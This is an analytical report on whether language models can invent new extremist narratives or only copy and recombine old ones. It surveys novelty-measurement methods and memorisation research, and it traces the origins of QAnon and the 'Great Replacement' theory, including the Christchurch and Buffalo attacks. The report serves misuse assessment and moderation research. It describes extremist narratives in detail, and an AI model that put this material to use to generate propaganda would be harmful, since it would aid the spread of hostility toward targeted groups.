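# Can language models invent new extremist narratives, or only recombine old ones?

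## What counts as a new extremist narrative

An extremist narrative is a story that blames a group's troubles on an enemy and presents hostility or violence as the answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such stories fluently and in any quantity. Researchers still disagree about whether a model can invent a new one, with an enemy nobody has blamed before or a plot nobody has alleged, or can only rework stories from its training data.

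The answer matters in practice to content moderators and to people who assess the misuse of AI. Moderators rely heavily on resemblance to known material. They use lists of known phrases, databases of known documents and images, and classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, usually after learning from labelled examples. All of these work best on stories that somebody has already seen and labelled. People who assess misuse ask about uplift, meaning what a tool lets a person do beyond what that person could do without it. Propagandists can already copy and paraphrase existing stories, so a model that only does the same adds speed, volume and a choice of languages. A model that could produce a story a movement would not have found by itself would provide a different kind of help, which is much harder to estimate.

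Writers on the subject use "invention" loosely. In the opinion post *Grievance, Pseudohistory, and AI*, Levenson, a doctoral student who works on AI and terrorism, expects generative AI to offer "truly unique opportunities for propagandistic invention and alchemy". But the narrative Levenson goes on to describe blames an outgroup for a grievance, distorts real historical events to suit the in-group, and leads its audience gradually from mild to extreme material. A writer could do all of that without inventing a new enemy or plot. So before asking whether models can invent narratives, it helps to define what they would have to change for a narrative to count as new.

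### The parts of a narrative

*Extremism* (Berger, 2018) defines extremism as the belief that one's own group, the in-group, cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against an out-group. The need for hostile action has to be unconditional. A football team wants to beat its rivals, but it can win without sabotaging them, so the rivalry isn't extremist. Berger also doesn't consider it extremist to disapprove of a religion's tenets, but he does consider it extremist to demand the arrest or deportation of all its followers.

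That definition supplies an in-group, an enemy and a remedy. A story needs two more parts to connect them: a grievance, which is what the in-group has suffered, and a plot, which is how the enemy caused it. In a made-up village, for example, the pumpkins have failed three years running, and someone circulates a leaflet among the allotment gardeners (the in-group). It says that the pumpkins died (the grievance) because the brass band (the enemy) plays its lowest notes at night to shake the roots loose (the plot), and that the village must drive out the band (the remedy). Real narratives usually have more characters, often including a visible enemy who does the damage and a hidden one who gives the orders.

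A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret plot of powerful actors, so it can supply the plot of an extremist narrative, but the two only partly overlap. *The content and spread of conspiracy theories* (Miani, 2023) mentions the beliefs that Elvis Presley is alive and that Paul McCartney is dead, neither of which involves hating anyone. An extremist narrative also doesn't need secrecy if its supposed enemy is invading openly.

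Coded language consists of words or symbols that carry a hostile meaning for insiders but look harmless to others. If the gardeners start saying "damp evening" when they mean the band, they are using a code. A meme is a phrase, image or format that people copy, alter and share, such as a drawing of a pumpkin with its fingers in its ears. Codes and memes spread a narrative, and they can be new even when the narrative is old. A filter that looks for "tuba" may well miss "damp evening", but the new phrase changes none of the story's five parts.

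### Five degrees of novelty

Novelty comes in degrees, and the leaflet can pass through five of them.

- Copying is reproducing existing text word for word or nearly so. A gardener photocopies the leaflet and corrects the spelling of "euphonium".
- Rewording says the same thing in new words: the tubas are killing the pumpkins, and the tubas have to go.
- Elaboration adds new claims or arguments to an existing narrative. The gardener points out that the conductor bought a book about soil in March, and that the band moved its rehearsals to Thursdays just before the first crop died.
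- Recombination joins parts of existing narratives in a way not seen before. The next village has long grumbled that its librarians hide the old drainage maps. Somebody now explains that the librarians slip the maps to the band, which aims its tubas down the drains.
- Invention introduces an enemy, plot or explanation that earlier narratives do not contain. A gardener announces that the pumpkins never failed at all. The inspectors of weights and measures have been making the kilogram slightly heavier every year, so that growers lose heart and give up their plots, and the county must chase the inspectors out.

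Whether a narrative counts as new depends on how closely one looks. A coarse enough description makes every narrative old, since the inspectors are one more secret group harming decent people, while a fine enough one makes even a photocopy with corrected spelling new. Asking about the five parts (who is the enemy, what did it do, by what means?) fixes the level of detail reasonably well, but some cases still require judgement. Customers have always suspected shopkeepers of leaning on the scales, so a heavier kilogram could be a new plot or the same complaint extended to a whole country. If somebody reprints the original leaflet with the church choir in place of the band, and nobody has ever blamed a choir for anything, this counts as invention under the definition, which seems generous. Saying which part is new is more informative than only labelling the narrative as new. Sensible judges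 will disagree most about the line between recombination and invention, which is unfortunately the line that matters in the dispute about language models.

The philosopher Margaret Boden draws similar distinctions for creativity in general. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and describes three ways of arriving at one. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", meaning an established style of thinking such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry, and finds ideas that the style already allowed but nobody had noticed. Transformational creativity changes the conceptual space itself, so that people can think things which the old style made unthinkable.

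Recombination is Boden's combinational kind of creativity. Elaboration is exploratory, usually in a humdrum way, while copying and rewording don't count as creative. Invention can be exploratory or transformational. The story about the inspectors has a new enemy and a new plot, but it is exploratory because it is still a recognisable secret-plot story. A transformation would have to change what such stories can be about. People have done this at least once in living memory, according to *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth*. Before the 1960s, conspiracy narratives generally blamed an outsider, such as Jews or communists, and reassured the in-group about its own identity. In the 1960s a second type appeared alongside them, which treats the basic institutions of society as suspect. Many present-day narratives mix the two.

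Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that nobody has had before (historical creativity). A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in the psychological sense, although Shakespeare made the comparison first. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether its training text contained the idea, and outsiders usually can't inspect that text. Moderators care more about the historical sense, because if a model puts together a story unaided that a pamphleteer also printed in 1890, somebody could at least find a record of it.

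Boden's scheme does not rule out machine invention, and *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. In the earlier essay, however, Boden warns about combinational creativity. A computer could produce new combinations of ideas for ever, but two ideas put together like marbles in a bag are worth nothing unless some intelligible path connects them. The librarians and the band make a story because maps lead to drains and drains lead to roots. Boden leaves aside whether a computer could ever be "really" creative and asks whether its products at least appear creative, which is the right question for anyone who has to deal with those products.

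The requirement that creative ideas be valuable is hard to apply to propaganda. Its nearest counterpart is uptake, which means people adopting a narrative, repeating it and building on it. Uptake is distinct from both novelty and fame, as surveys about QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a cabal of child abusers, show. *The revelations of Q* reports that the share of Americans who had never heard of QAnon fell from 76% in February 2020 to 39% in March 2021. Belief hardly changed over roughly the same period. In the polls collected in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, 5% of respondents called themselves believers in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021. Meanwhile about a third of respondents, several times as many, agreed with the old accusation that elites in government and Hollywood run a huge child sex trafficking racket.

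### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, which covers trillions of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, developers use sample answers, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable results to make the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. When somebody types a request, the software runs the function on it, picks one token according to the probabilities (usually with some randomness), adds that token to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole answer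 is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token and the bar means "given". The model can do this without looking up any stored document, although it can reproduce word for word a passage that occurred often in training. It can also produce sentences nobody has written before. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't rule out any of the five degrees, from copying to invention, and only evidence about actual outputs can narrow them down.

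### How original are people?

A model's originality is best judged against what human propagandists actually produce, and hardly any of them invent a wholly new narrative. *A chilling thought*, a February 2023 article by the conspiracy theory researcher Blaskiewicz, observes that conspiracy theories "tend to be variations on a very few themes". The exception it gives is the British author David Icke, who took the Moon for a spaceship. Blaskiewicz asked ChatGPT for a completely new theory and got a secret group that manipulates the media in order to set up a world government. Blaskiewicz then wondered whether it had been misguided to look for novelty in a system built out of existing texts. One conversation with an early chatbot doesn't settle much, and the same reasoning would rule out novelty from human conspiracy theorists, who have also read the earlier stories.

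The closest thing to a measurement of this is a study of compound nouns. English speakers often name a new thing by putting two or more nouns together, as in "mind control" or "carbon dioxide", and each combination reflects a small creative choice. *Loose and Tight* (Miani, van der Plas and Bangerter, 2024) extracted 1,713,568 such compounds from a collection of conspiracist and mainstream web documents on matching topics. Miani's thesis contains a draft of the study with the details. The collection held 23,937 conspiracist documents and 72,806 mainstream ones from 150 websites, and the study compared the two groups on ten measures borrowed from creativity research. In the table, a positive figure means that the conspiracist texts scored higher.

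| What the researchers measured | How they measured it | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | How seldom the compound occurs in Google's corpus of digitised books | +0.163 |
| Newness | How recently it first appeared in those books | +0.070 |
| Distance in meaning | How seldom its words keep company in Wikipedia | +0.146 |
| Metaphor | How far its words differ in concreteness | +0.045 |
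| Difficulty of the words | The age at which people typically learn them | +0.100 |
| Length | Number of nouns in the compound | +0.038 |
| Frequency of use | Compounds per word of text | −0.128 |
| Variety of compounds | Share of compounds in a document that are not repeats | −0.034 |
| Variety of topics | Number of topics the compounds cover | −0.214 |
| Fit | How specific the compound is to its document | −0.111 |

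So the conspiracist writers coined rarer compounds out of more distant words, but used them rigidly, repeating them across different contexts. All ten differences are statistically reliable but small. Their average, the overall difference in creativity, was practically zero (0.0007 of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.09). That average is somewhat suspect because it combines six positive differences and four negative ones, all weighted equally, and a different choice of measures would have changed it. The contrast between how loosely the writers coined compounds and how rigidly they used them is a more trustworthy finding.

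The draft leans towards "overinclusive thinking" as an explanation for this style, meaning that a person generates far-fetched associations and fails to weed them out. The published paper describes loosely defined conceptual boundaries among the writers and adds a social motive, since unusual words can signal status or group membership. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Miani also cautioned in an interview (Dolan, 2024, *Innovative but inflexible*) that specialist writers with persuasive goals probably produced the texts, so the results are weak evidence of how ordinary believers think or write.

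A bigger limitation for this report is that noun compounds are part of a narrative's wording. A writer can coin a new compound for an enemy people have blamed since the Middle Ages, and the study would count the compound as original. It shows that human conspiracy writers are good at rewording, though rather repetitive. It doesn't count new enemies or new plots, and no comparable study seems to have done so. Another chapter of Miani's thesis, which compares whole documents from the same collection, comes slightly closer. It finds that individual conspiracist texts cover more topics than mainstream ones, but as a group resemble one another more than mainstream ones do. The pattern held in smaller sets of documents matched for topic or for length. This is what one would expect if conspiracist authors all draw on the same stock of material.

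In *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, Miani, Adornetti and colleagues tested whether people with a stable tendency to see conspiracies would write conspiratorial interpretations unprompted. They had 385 people watch an ambiguous apocalyptic thriller and write an essay about its meaning. People with that tendency used more conspiracy vocabulary, more sophisticated words and more complex sentences. But the results surprised the researchers, who consider the possibility that the tendency "may not directly translate into conspiratorial narratives". They suggest that modest contributions from many people could build up over time into a full theory, though their experiment did not test this. If they are right, the fair human comparison for one chatbot answer is one person's essay, and most such essays contain no new narrative. QAnon would be a poor comparison because a crowd developed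 it over several years.

### QAnon and the "Great Replacement"

QAnon began in October 2017 on the anonymous message board 4chan, with cryptic posts by someone who claimed to have a top-secret government clearance. Its followers believe that Donald Trump is waging a secret war on a cabal of child abusers that includes leading Democrats, and many add that the cabal extracts a drug from children's blood. These accusations are false and very old. The New Republic's *QAnon, Blood Libel, and the Satanic Panic* traces them to Norwich in 1144, where local Jews were accused of killing a boy in a ritual. By 1235 accusers in France had added the consumption of blood to the charge. The historian Norman Cohn placed such accusations in a wider pattern he called the "nocturnal ritual fantasy", which Romans used against early Christians, and Christians later used against Jews, witches and heretics. The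 fantasy returned in the United States in the 1980s as a panic about Satanists in day-care centres. Parents in California dug up the grounds of a preschool in 1985 to look for secret tunnels, and a similar rumour spread online in 2020 about tunnels full of caged children under Central Park.

QAnon combines a plot for world domination with child murder, a combination that is more than eight hundred years old. JTA, a Jewish news agency, quotes the genocide scholar Gregory Stanton, who calls QAnon both the latest version of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a fabricated record of a Jewish plot to rule the world, and a revamped blood libel. Those look like two separate sources, because the *Protocols* contain no blood libel, as The Irish Times' *Anti-Semitism lurks behind modern conspiracy theories* points out. But the monk who wrote up the Norwich case in 1173 had already linked child murder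 to an international committee. He described a yearly secret meeting of rabbis in Narbonne, which supposedly drew lots to decide which country would supply the next victim.

QAnon added some new elements. It named a chemical that the blood supposedly yielded, which elaborated on the older story. The cabal's members were current politicians and celebrities, although the "Pizzagate" story of 2016 had already accused people around Hillary Clinton. Michigan Public (2021) names QAnon's political character as its biggest difference from the panic of the 1980s. The best candidate for an invention is probably QAnon's hero. Accusers in earlier panics demanded that the authorities act, whereas in QAnon the head of state is already acting in secret and believers are meant to read the signs. Followers also took part in a new way. They spent years decoding more than 4,000 terse posts, whose style the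 language model GPT-3 later proved able to imitate, and their interpretations became part of the theory. This changed the way the story grew more than its content.

The "Great Replacement" is the false claim that non-white and non-Christian immigrants are replacing the white Christian population of Europe, in most versions because a political elite planned it. The French writer Renaud Camus used the phrase in print in 2010 and as a book title in 2011. Orban, in *L'obsession remplaciste en France avant Renaud Camus*, confirms that Camus coined it. Several French news organisations had credited it to a 1900 novel by the nationalist Maurice Barrès, but the word "replacement" does not appear in that book. Orban finds the idea itself in French writing from the nineteenth century onwards, aimed at different groups. In 1886 Édouard Drumont accused Jews of displacing the natural rulers of France,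 though not its population. In 1897 Jacques Bertillon, worried by low birth rates, described foreigners taking the places of French people who had never been born. In 1913 Paul Leroy-Beaulieu feared settlements of Belgians, Poles, Germans and Italians. An army officer also published novels in which armies from Africa (1896) and Asia (1905) overrun Europe.

The most consequential change came in 1960, when Maurice Bardèche, a French fascist and Holocaust denier writing as the colonial empires were collapsing, reversed the roles of victim and oppressor. He claimed that the colonised peoples were the real racists and that white Europeans were fighting for biological survival against the revenge of the colonised. Wolin (2022), in *The Leprosy of the Soul in Our Time*, treats this as a turning point, and Orban notes that a defensive posture is easier to spread than an offensive one. If any step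 in this history counts as invention, it is probably this one, because it introduces an explanation, revenge for colonial rule, that reorganises the rest of the narrative. The idea of an invasion, however, had been in print since 1896.

Wolin judges Camus, by comparison, to be "more of a popularizer than an originator." Camus added a two-word name that made an old story easy to repeat, so it worked as a meme. His book drew little notice in 2011, and its thesis found an audience only in 2015, when large numbers of refugees from the Middle East were arriving in Europe. The text was the same in both years, so events and audiences must have made the difference. In March 2019, a gunman who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, gave his manifesto the same title as Camus's book. Three years later, another gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, after posting a document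 with passages copied directly from the Christchurch manifesto.

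## How the novelty of a text is measured

Historians traced the origins of QAnon and the "Great Replacement" by reading old books and pamphlets. Language models produce too much text for anyone to check this way, so researchers use automatic measures. Most of these come from research on stories, poems and scientific ideas rather than propaganda, and most measure wording, although the dispute is about whether the enemies and plots are new.

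### Matching runs of words

The simplest measure is the share of a text's n-grams that don't appear in a large reference collection. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or letters. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, illustrate the measure with a collection that contains only "hello" and "world", and the test text "lloyd". One of the five letters is new (the y), as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triplets and both runs of four. The share of new n-grams rises from 20% to 100% as n goes from 1 to 4, so a claim that a text is "90% novel" can't be interpreted without knowing n.

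The figure also has to be compared with one for human writing. Merrill and colleagues generated text with Pythia-12B, a model whose training data are public, and searched those data for it. Of the model's runs of ten tokens, 93% were new, compared with 98% for Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the training data's cutoff date. For pairs of tokens, the model's share was higher than the human one, at 8% compared with 5%. The researchers also tried human documents held back from the same collection, but a quarter of those shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. People don't repeat 50 tokens by accident, so the collection must have contained duplicates, and using those documents as the comparison would have understated the novelty of human writing.

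A widely used refinement is the Creativity Index, the work of Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. It starts from L-uniqueness, which is the share of a text's words that lie in no n-gram of length L or more found in the reference collection. Suppose one of the allotment gardeners writes:

> At the end of the day, tubas wither pumpkins, yet around our soggy allotments nobody wants to talk about it.

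The sentence has 20 words. Say that a search finds "at the end of the day" and "nobody wants to talk about it", each six words long, and no other match of five words or more. Twelve words lie in matched runs and eight don't, so the 5-uniqueness is 8/20 = 0.40. The 6-uniqueness is also 0.40. From L = 7 upwards neither run is long enough to count, and the uniqueness is 1. The index adds up these values over a range of L, for instance from 5 to 12:

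uniq(5) + uniq(6) + uniq(7) + … + uniq(12) = 0.40 + 0.40 + 6 × 1.00 = 6.80

The maximum is 8. Some researchers report the average instead, which is 0.85 here. If they stopped at L = 7, the average for the same sentence would drop to 0.60.

Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for phrases that matched human and model writing. On average, professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher for novelty than models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the human lead for novels grew from 52.2% to 102.5%, so some of the models' apparently new phrases were evidently near-copies of web text.

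The choice of collection may reverse a result. Lu and colleagues found that post-training with human ratings lowered the index by 30.1%. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the models' own training data instead of a general web collection, and found that OLMo-7B was more original after post-training than before. In lines of poetry, the share of unseen five-token runs rose from 0.413 to 0.705. They had only one such pair to compare, and suspect that the different collections explain the disagreement with Lu and colleagues.

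An n-gram search can identify copying, and adding paraphrase matching catches some rewording. Any text that these methods can't match to earlier text gets the same high score, whether or not its idea is new. A gardener who rewords an old accusation as "euphonium murmurs unsettle gourd cultivation" will score close to the maximum. A new story about inspectors who make the kilogram heavier would score low if its author wrote in clichés.

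### Distances in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a word or text so that similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and two texts can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their arrows a and b, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. The novelty of a text is then its distance from the nearest known text.

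Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026), in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, applied embeddings to real conspiracy theories. They collected 446,829 English-language Twitter posts about COVID-19 from January 2020 to November 2022 and linked any two posts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.88. Posts joined by a chain of links counted as one claim. The last posts in a long chain can differ considerably from the first, and they measured this drift. Claims that drifted were 27% more likely to persist than claims that didn't. This is an association, and a claim that survives longer also has more time to drift.

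Embeddings are better than n-grams at recognising that a reworded text is an old one, but they are much less help with the higher degrees of novelty. The procedure that Cheng and colleagues used would count a post with no neighbour above 0.88 as a new claim, whether it contained a new plot or just expressed an old one strangely. Embeddings can also miss novelty. The version of the leaflet that blames the church choir has a new enemy, but it differs from the original by only a word or two, so its embedding may be almost the same.

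An embedding model trained on recent text can make an older idea seem less novel than it was. Such a model has learned to associate telephones with cameras, so a 1985 proposal to combine them would look ordinary. *SciTBERT* (2026) addresses this problem for scientific and technical documents by providing thirteen embedding models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained only on text from that year or earlier. Researchers can then compare a document with what people knew when it was written.

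### Graphs of who does what to whom

A more promising approach reconstructs the story and ignores its wording. In *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks*, Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues (2020) treat every post as a fragment of a larger story. Their software breaks sentences into triples of actor, relation and actor, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for, and merges phrases that refer to the same person, place or thing. It then builds a graph with the merged items as nodes and the relations as edges.

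To label an edge, the software searches for verbs that are unusually common in sentences about the two nodes it connects. It scores each verb by ln(P_pair / P_corpus), where P_pair is the verb's share of all verbs in those sentences and P_corpus is its share in the whole collection. If "loosen" makes up 5% of the verbs in sentences about tubas and roots but 0.1% of verbs in the collection, it scores ln 50, or about 3.9. The verb "is" will be about equally common in both, so it scores close to zero.

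The table puts the leaflet about the brass band next to a second text that has no two consecutive words in common with it.

| Edge in the graph | Leaflet | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| band → plays → low notes | The brass band plays its lowest notes at night. | Someone is out after dark with a euphonium again. |
| low notes → loosen → roots | The notes shake the roots loose. | Deep brass makes soil shiver, and shivering soil lets go. |
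| loose roots → kill → pumpkins | So the pumpkins died. | Hence three autumns of bare vines. |
| village → must expel → band | The village must drive out the band. | Neighbours, fold up their music stands and show them the road. |

Every sentence of the second text is new, and the text would have the maximum Creativity Index if the leaflet were the reference collection. But its graph has the same four edges as the leaflet's, so it is only a rewording.

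The higher degrees of novelty correspond fairly well to changes in the graph. Elaboration attaches new nodes, such as the book about soil that the conductor bought, to existing ones. Recombination adds an edge between two previously unconnected groups of nodes, as when the librarians pass the old drainage maps to the band. Invention should add nodes and edges that match nothing in any earlier graph, as the inspectors and their kilogram would.

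Tangherlini and colleagues found something very like recombination in the Pizzagate story. They compared 17,498 posts about it with 385 news reports on "Bridgegate", a real plot in which associates of New Jersey's governor closed lanes to a bridge in 2013 to punish a mayor. The Pizzagate graph joined several areas of life that normally have little contact. It broke into separate pieces when the researchers removed a single node, WikiLeaks, whose published emails the believers claimed to be decoding. The Bridgegate graph did not depend on any small set of nodes, because its characters had many dealings with one another before the plot. The researchers present this contrast as a hypothesis about conspiracy theories, which is all that one case of each kind can support.

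The method has practical weaknesses. In the last row of the table, software could easily take "them" to mean the music stands and record that the village expelled those. Tangherlini and colleagues report pronoun errors of this kind, and say that some nodes and relations still need labelling by hand. The level of detail matters here too. The choir version of the leaflet counts as new if the graph has separate nodes for "band" and "choir", but not if both are labelled "local musicians". Real conspiracy theories also change through this kind of substitution. Cheng and colleagues mention stories about a laboratory origin of the coronavirus, which first named an institute in Wuhan, then one in Winnipeg and then a US military laboratory, while the core assertion stayed the same.

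More recent graph methods need less hand-labelling. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues, 2026) lets a model learn which entities belong together, without a fixed list of roles, and uses the graphs to separate conspiratorial Telegram messages about the pandemic from merely critical ones. On average, 75.2% of a graph could be deleted without changing its classification, so the classification depends mostly on a few entities. The system recognises a type of story but doesn't test whether the story is new. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compares human encyclopaedia articles with AI-generated counterparts as graphs of who acts on whom, regardless of phrasing. Comparing a model's narratives with an archive of earlier ones in the same way would test for invention far more directly than counting n-grams.

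### Asking writers, or asking a model

Another way to measure novelty is to ask people to judge it. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. In the main study, half the passages came from New Yorker fiction and half from OLMo models, whose training data are public. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The study collected 8,618 annotations and compared them with the expressions' n-gram novelty.

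An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But among the quarter of expressions with the most n-gram novelty, about 91% of the annotations were not "creative". That high share partly reflects how few expressions the writers marked as novel overall, which was only 7%. The errors in the other direction are more informative. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here". In a small follow-up, GPT-5 wrote "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is rare but did not suit its passage.

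In the OLMo text, higher n-gram novelty was associated with a poorer fit to the context, but the human text showed no such relation. A model's text can therefore score high because it is nonsense. Padmakumar and colleagues guard against this by combining the share of unseen n-grams (o) with a quality score (q) in a harmonic mean, 2oq / (o + q), which is low if either value is low. Gibberish with o = 0.9 and q = 0.1 gets 0.18. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to score quality because human ratings would have cost too much.

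Evidence on how well models judge novelty is mixed. Saakyan and colleagues found that a model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences on a separate dataset better than an n-gram measure did. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found that a model judge did much worse on 100 human-written and 100 machine-written short stories. Human readers rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every machine story a 5. Its ratings of surprise in the human stories had practically no relation to the readers' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01). The results may differ partly because the first study's judges rated single expressions and the second's rated whole stories.

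In the work of Tutone and colleagues, the judge's creativity scores correlated most closely with its scores for elaboration, meaning the amount of detail. This is the most worrying detail of their work for extremist narratives, because such a judge would probably rate a highly detailed old narrative as new. The Creativity Index did no better, and its correlation with the readers' creativity ratings was 0.07.

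*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the index on three kinds of text. The index separated human plots from machine plots, with averages of 0.72 and 0.53, but it gave accepted and rejected research papers the same average, 0.71. The researchers counted every human plot as creative and every machine plot as uncreative, so the index may only have been detecting machine prose, and acceptance at a conference is a doubtful sign of novelty. The most relevant comparison here was the third, between unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems. The researchers had rephrased both in a consistent style, so they differed in the idea but hardly at all in the prose. The averages were 0.76 and 0.75. An index that can't distinguish ideas under those conditions is unlikely to distinguish plots. The model judge did better on the same solutions, but in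 repeated trials model judges reached the same verdict three times in a row in only 40% of cases.

In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks and found that novelty scores often had a weak or negative correlation with the other scores. They also distinguish novelty from diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ from one another. Claims about inventive models often confuse the two. A model's output is diverse if it writes a hundred very different leaflets, but it isn't novel if each leaflet has appeared before.

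### Why a failed search proves little

Searching for earlier versions of a narrative can show with a single match that it is old, but can't prove that it is new, no matter how many searches find nothing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about scientific hypotheses, and recommends searching papers, preprints, patents, databases and any sources the model itself could use. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading chatbots because the companies don't disclose it, which is why so many of the studies above use OLMo and Pythia, whose training data is public.

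When Lu, Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-4, searching their web collection would have made the model look far too original, because the collection ended two years before GPT-4's knowledge did and the model had also learned from private data. They instead built a reference collection from text by three other models of about the same age. On that basis, human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But this method measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models, and a phrase it took from a private source would still count as original.

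Extremist material is harder to search than scientific literature. Tangherlini and colleagues note that posts on conspiracy forums refer to offline conversations and inaccessible websites, use coded language, and sometimes disappear along with the whole forum. No search covers private chat groups. If a developer collected a forum's posts before it closed, the training data might contain one of the few surviving copies. People also misattribute ideas even when the sources are published, as happened with the "Great Replacement".

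### Models whose training text stops at a date

In a cleaner design, developers train a model only on text from before a certain date, and researchers test whether it can produce ideas that first appeared later. If it does, it can't have copied them.

Simpler versions of the design can't guarantee that a model lacks later knowledge. One can tell a modern model to behave as if it were 1930, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years. One can also block a model's access to recent documents. *IdeaScientist* (2026) blocked access to scientific papers published from January 2026 onwards, then asked five models about ten of those papers and found no reliable recall. It still doesn't treat the result as proof that the models had never been exposed to the papers.

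So the model has to be trained from scratch, and several such models now exist. The largest described here is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The collection page for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* also offers a second model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but not restricted to old text, so that researchers can separate the effect of the date from that of the model's size. The training text for the much smaller *GPT-1905* ends just before Einstein published special relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a third English model, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one for classical Chinese.

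Keeping later knowledge out is difficult even then. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* quotes talkie stating that Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937. *A Language Model from 1913* checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, measuring the probability the model assigns to a description of each event and testing whether it can answer a question about it. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. *Lüshi-1840* uses chronicles that historians compiled after the cutoff, and measures the probability the model assigns to the text about each year. The model did assign lower probabilities to later years, but so did other models of older Chinese text, including some whose training texts don't end in 1840, so the test cannot confirm the exact cutoff date.

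There are proposals for measuring invention itself, but hardly any results. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing whether the model can come up with things people invented after its training cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the photocopier. It also repeats the question of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

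Conspiracy theories that treat society's basic institutions as suspect could serve as a test, since this type appeared three decades after talkie's training text ends. Researchers could ask talkie and its twin to explain a series of made-up, harmless events, and count how often each model produces a story of that type. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as a match and how many attempts each model gets, because a model that writes ten thousand stories will produce something modern by chance. They would also have to look for forerunners in the training text, all of which talkie's developers can search.

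A negative result would be hard to interpret. With 260 billion tokens of training text, talkie is small by current standards, so its failures would be weak evidence about the leading models. The test also counts only inventions that people have made. If a model invented a plot that nobody has thought of, the scorers would mark it as a miss.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* considers a forward-looking test the strongest evidence of discovery. Researchers pick an unsolved problem, record the set-up before anyone knows the answer, and have others confirm the result by experiment or proof. A narrative can't be confirmed in either way. The nearest equivalent would be to measure whether people adopt it, but no responsible researcher could release a new extremist narrative to find out.

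## Why models copy, converge or produce something new

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether a model can invent a plot, but research on model writing in general gives some idea of what to expect. Models sometimes repeat their training text, very often return to the same few ideas, and occasionally produce something that no earlier text contains. Almost all of this evidence comes from harmless material such as short stories, poems and web pages.

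### Repeating the training text

When a passage occurs very often in the training text, a model given its opening words can become far more likely to continue with the rest of the passage than with anything else. Researchers call this memorisation. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a model can also memorise text by combining passages that only partly overlap, which is how slogans and chain letters usually circulate.

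Larger models memorise more of their training data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorised share rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size, although OLMo 3 memorises less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found the same effect of size in two Llama models. These models also recalled the beginnings of repeated excerpts much better than later passages. Later training can also increase copying. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models reproduced 2.5 to more than 15 times as much text from published books after fine-tuning.

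In an early study of this problem for conspiracy theories, *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) gave GPT-2, a tiny model by present standards, neutral openings on 17 topics such as the Moon landing and the Kennedy assassination, and had it continue each one 20 times. Crowd workers compared the 340 continuations with summaries of the known theories. Nearly 10% of the texts from the largest version tested, with 762 million parameters, affirmed a known theory, compared with about half that share for the version with 345 million and little more than 1% for the one with 117 million. The share also tended to rise as the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

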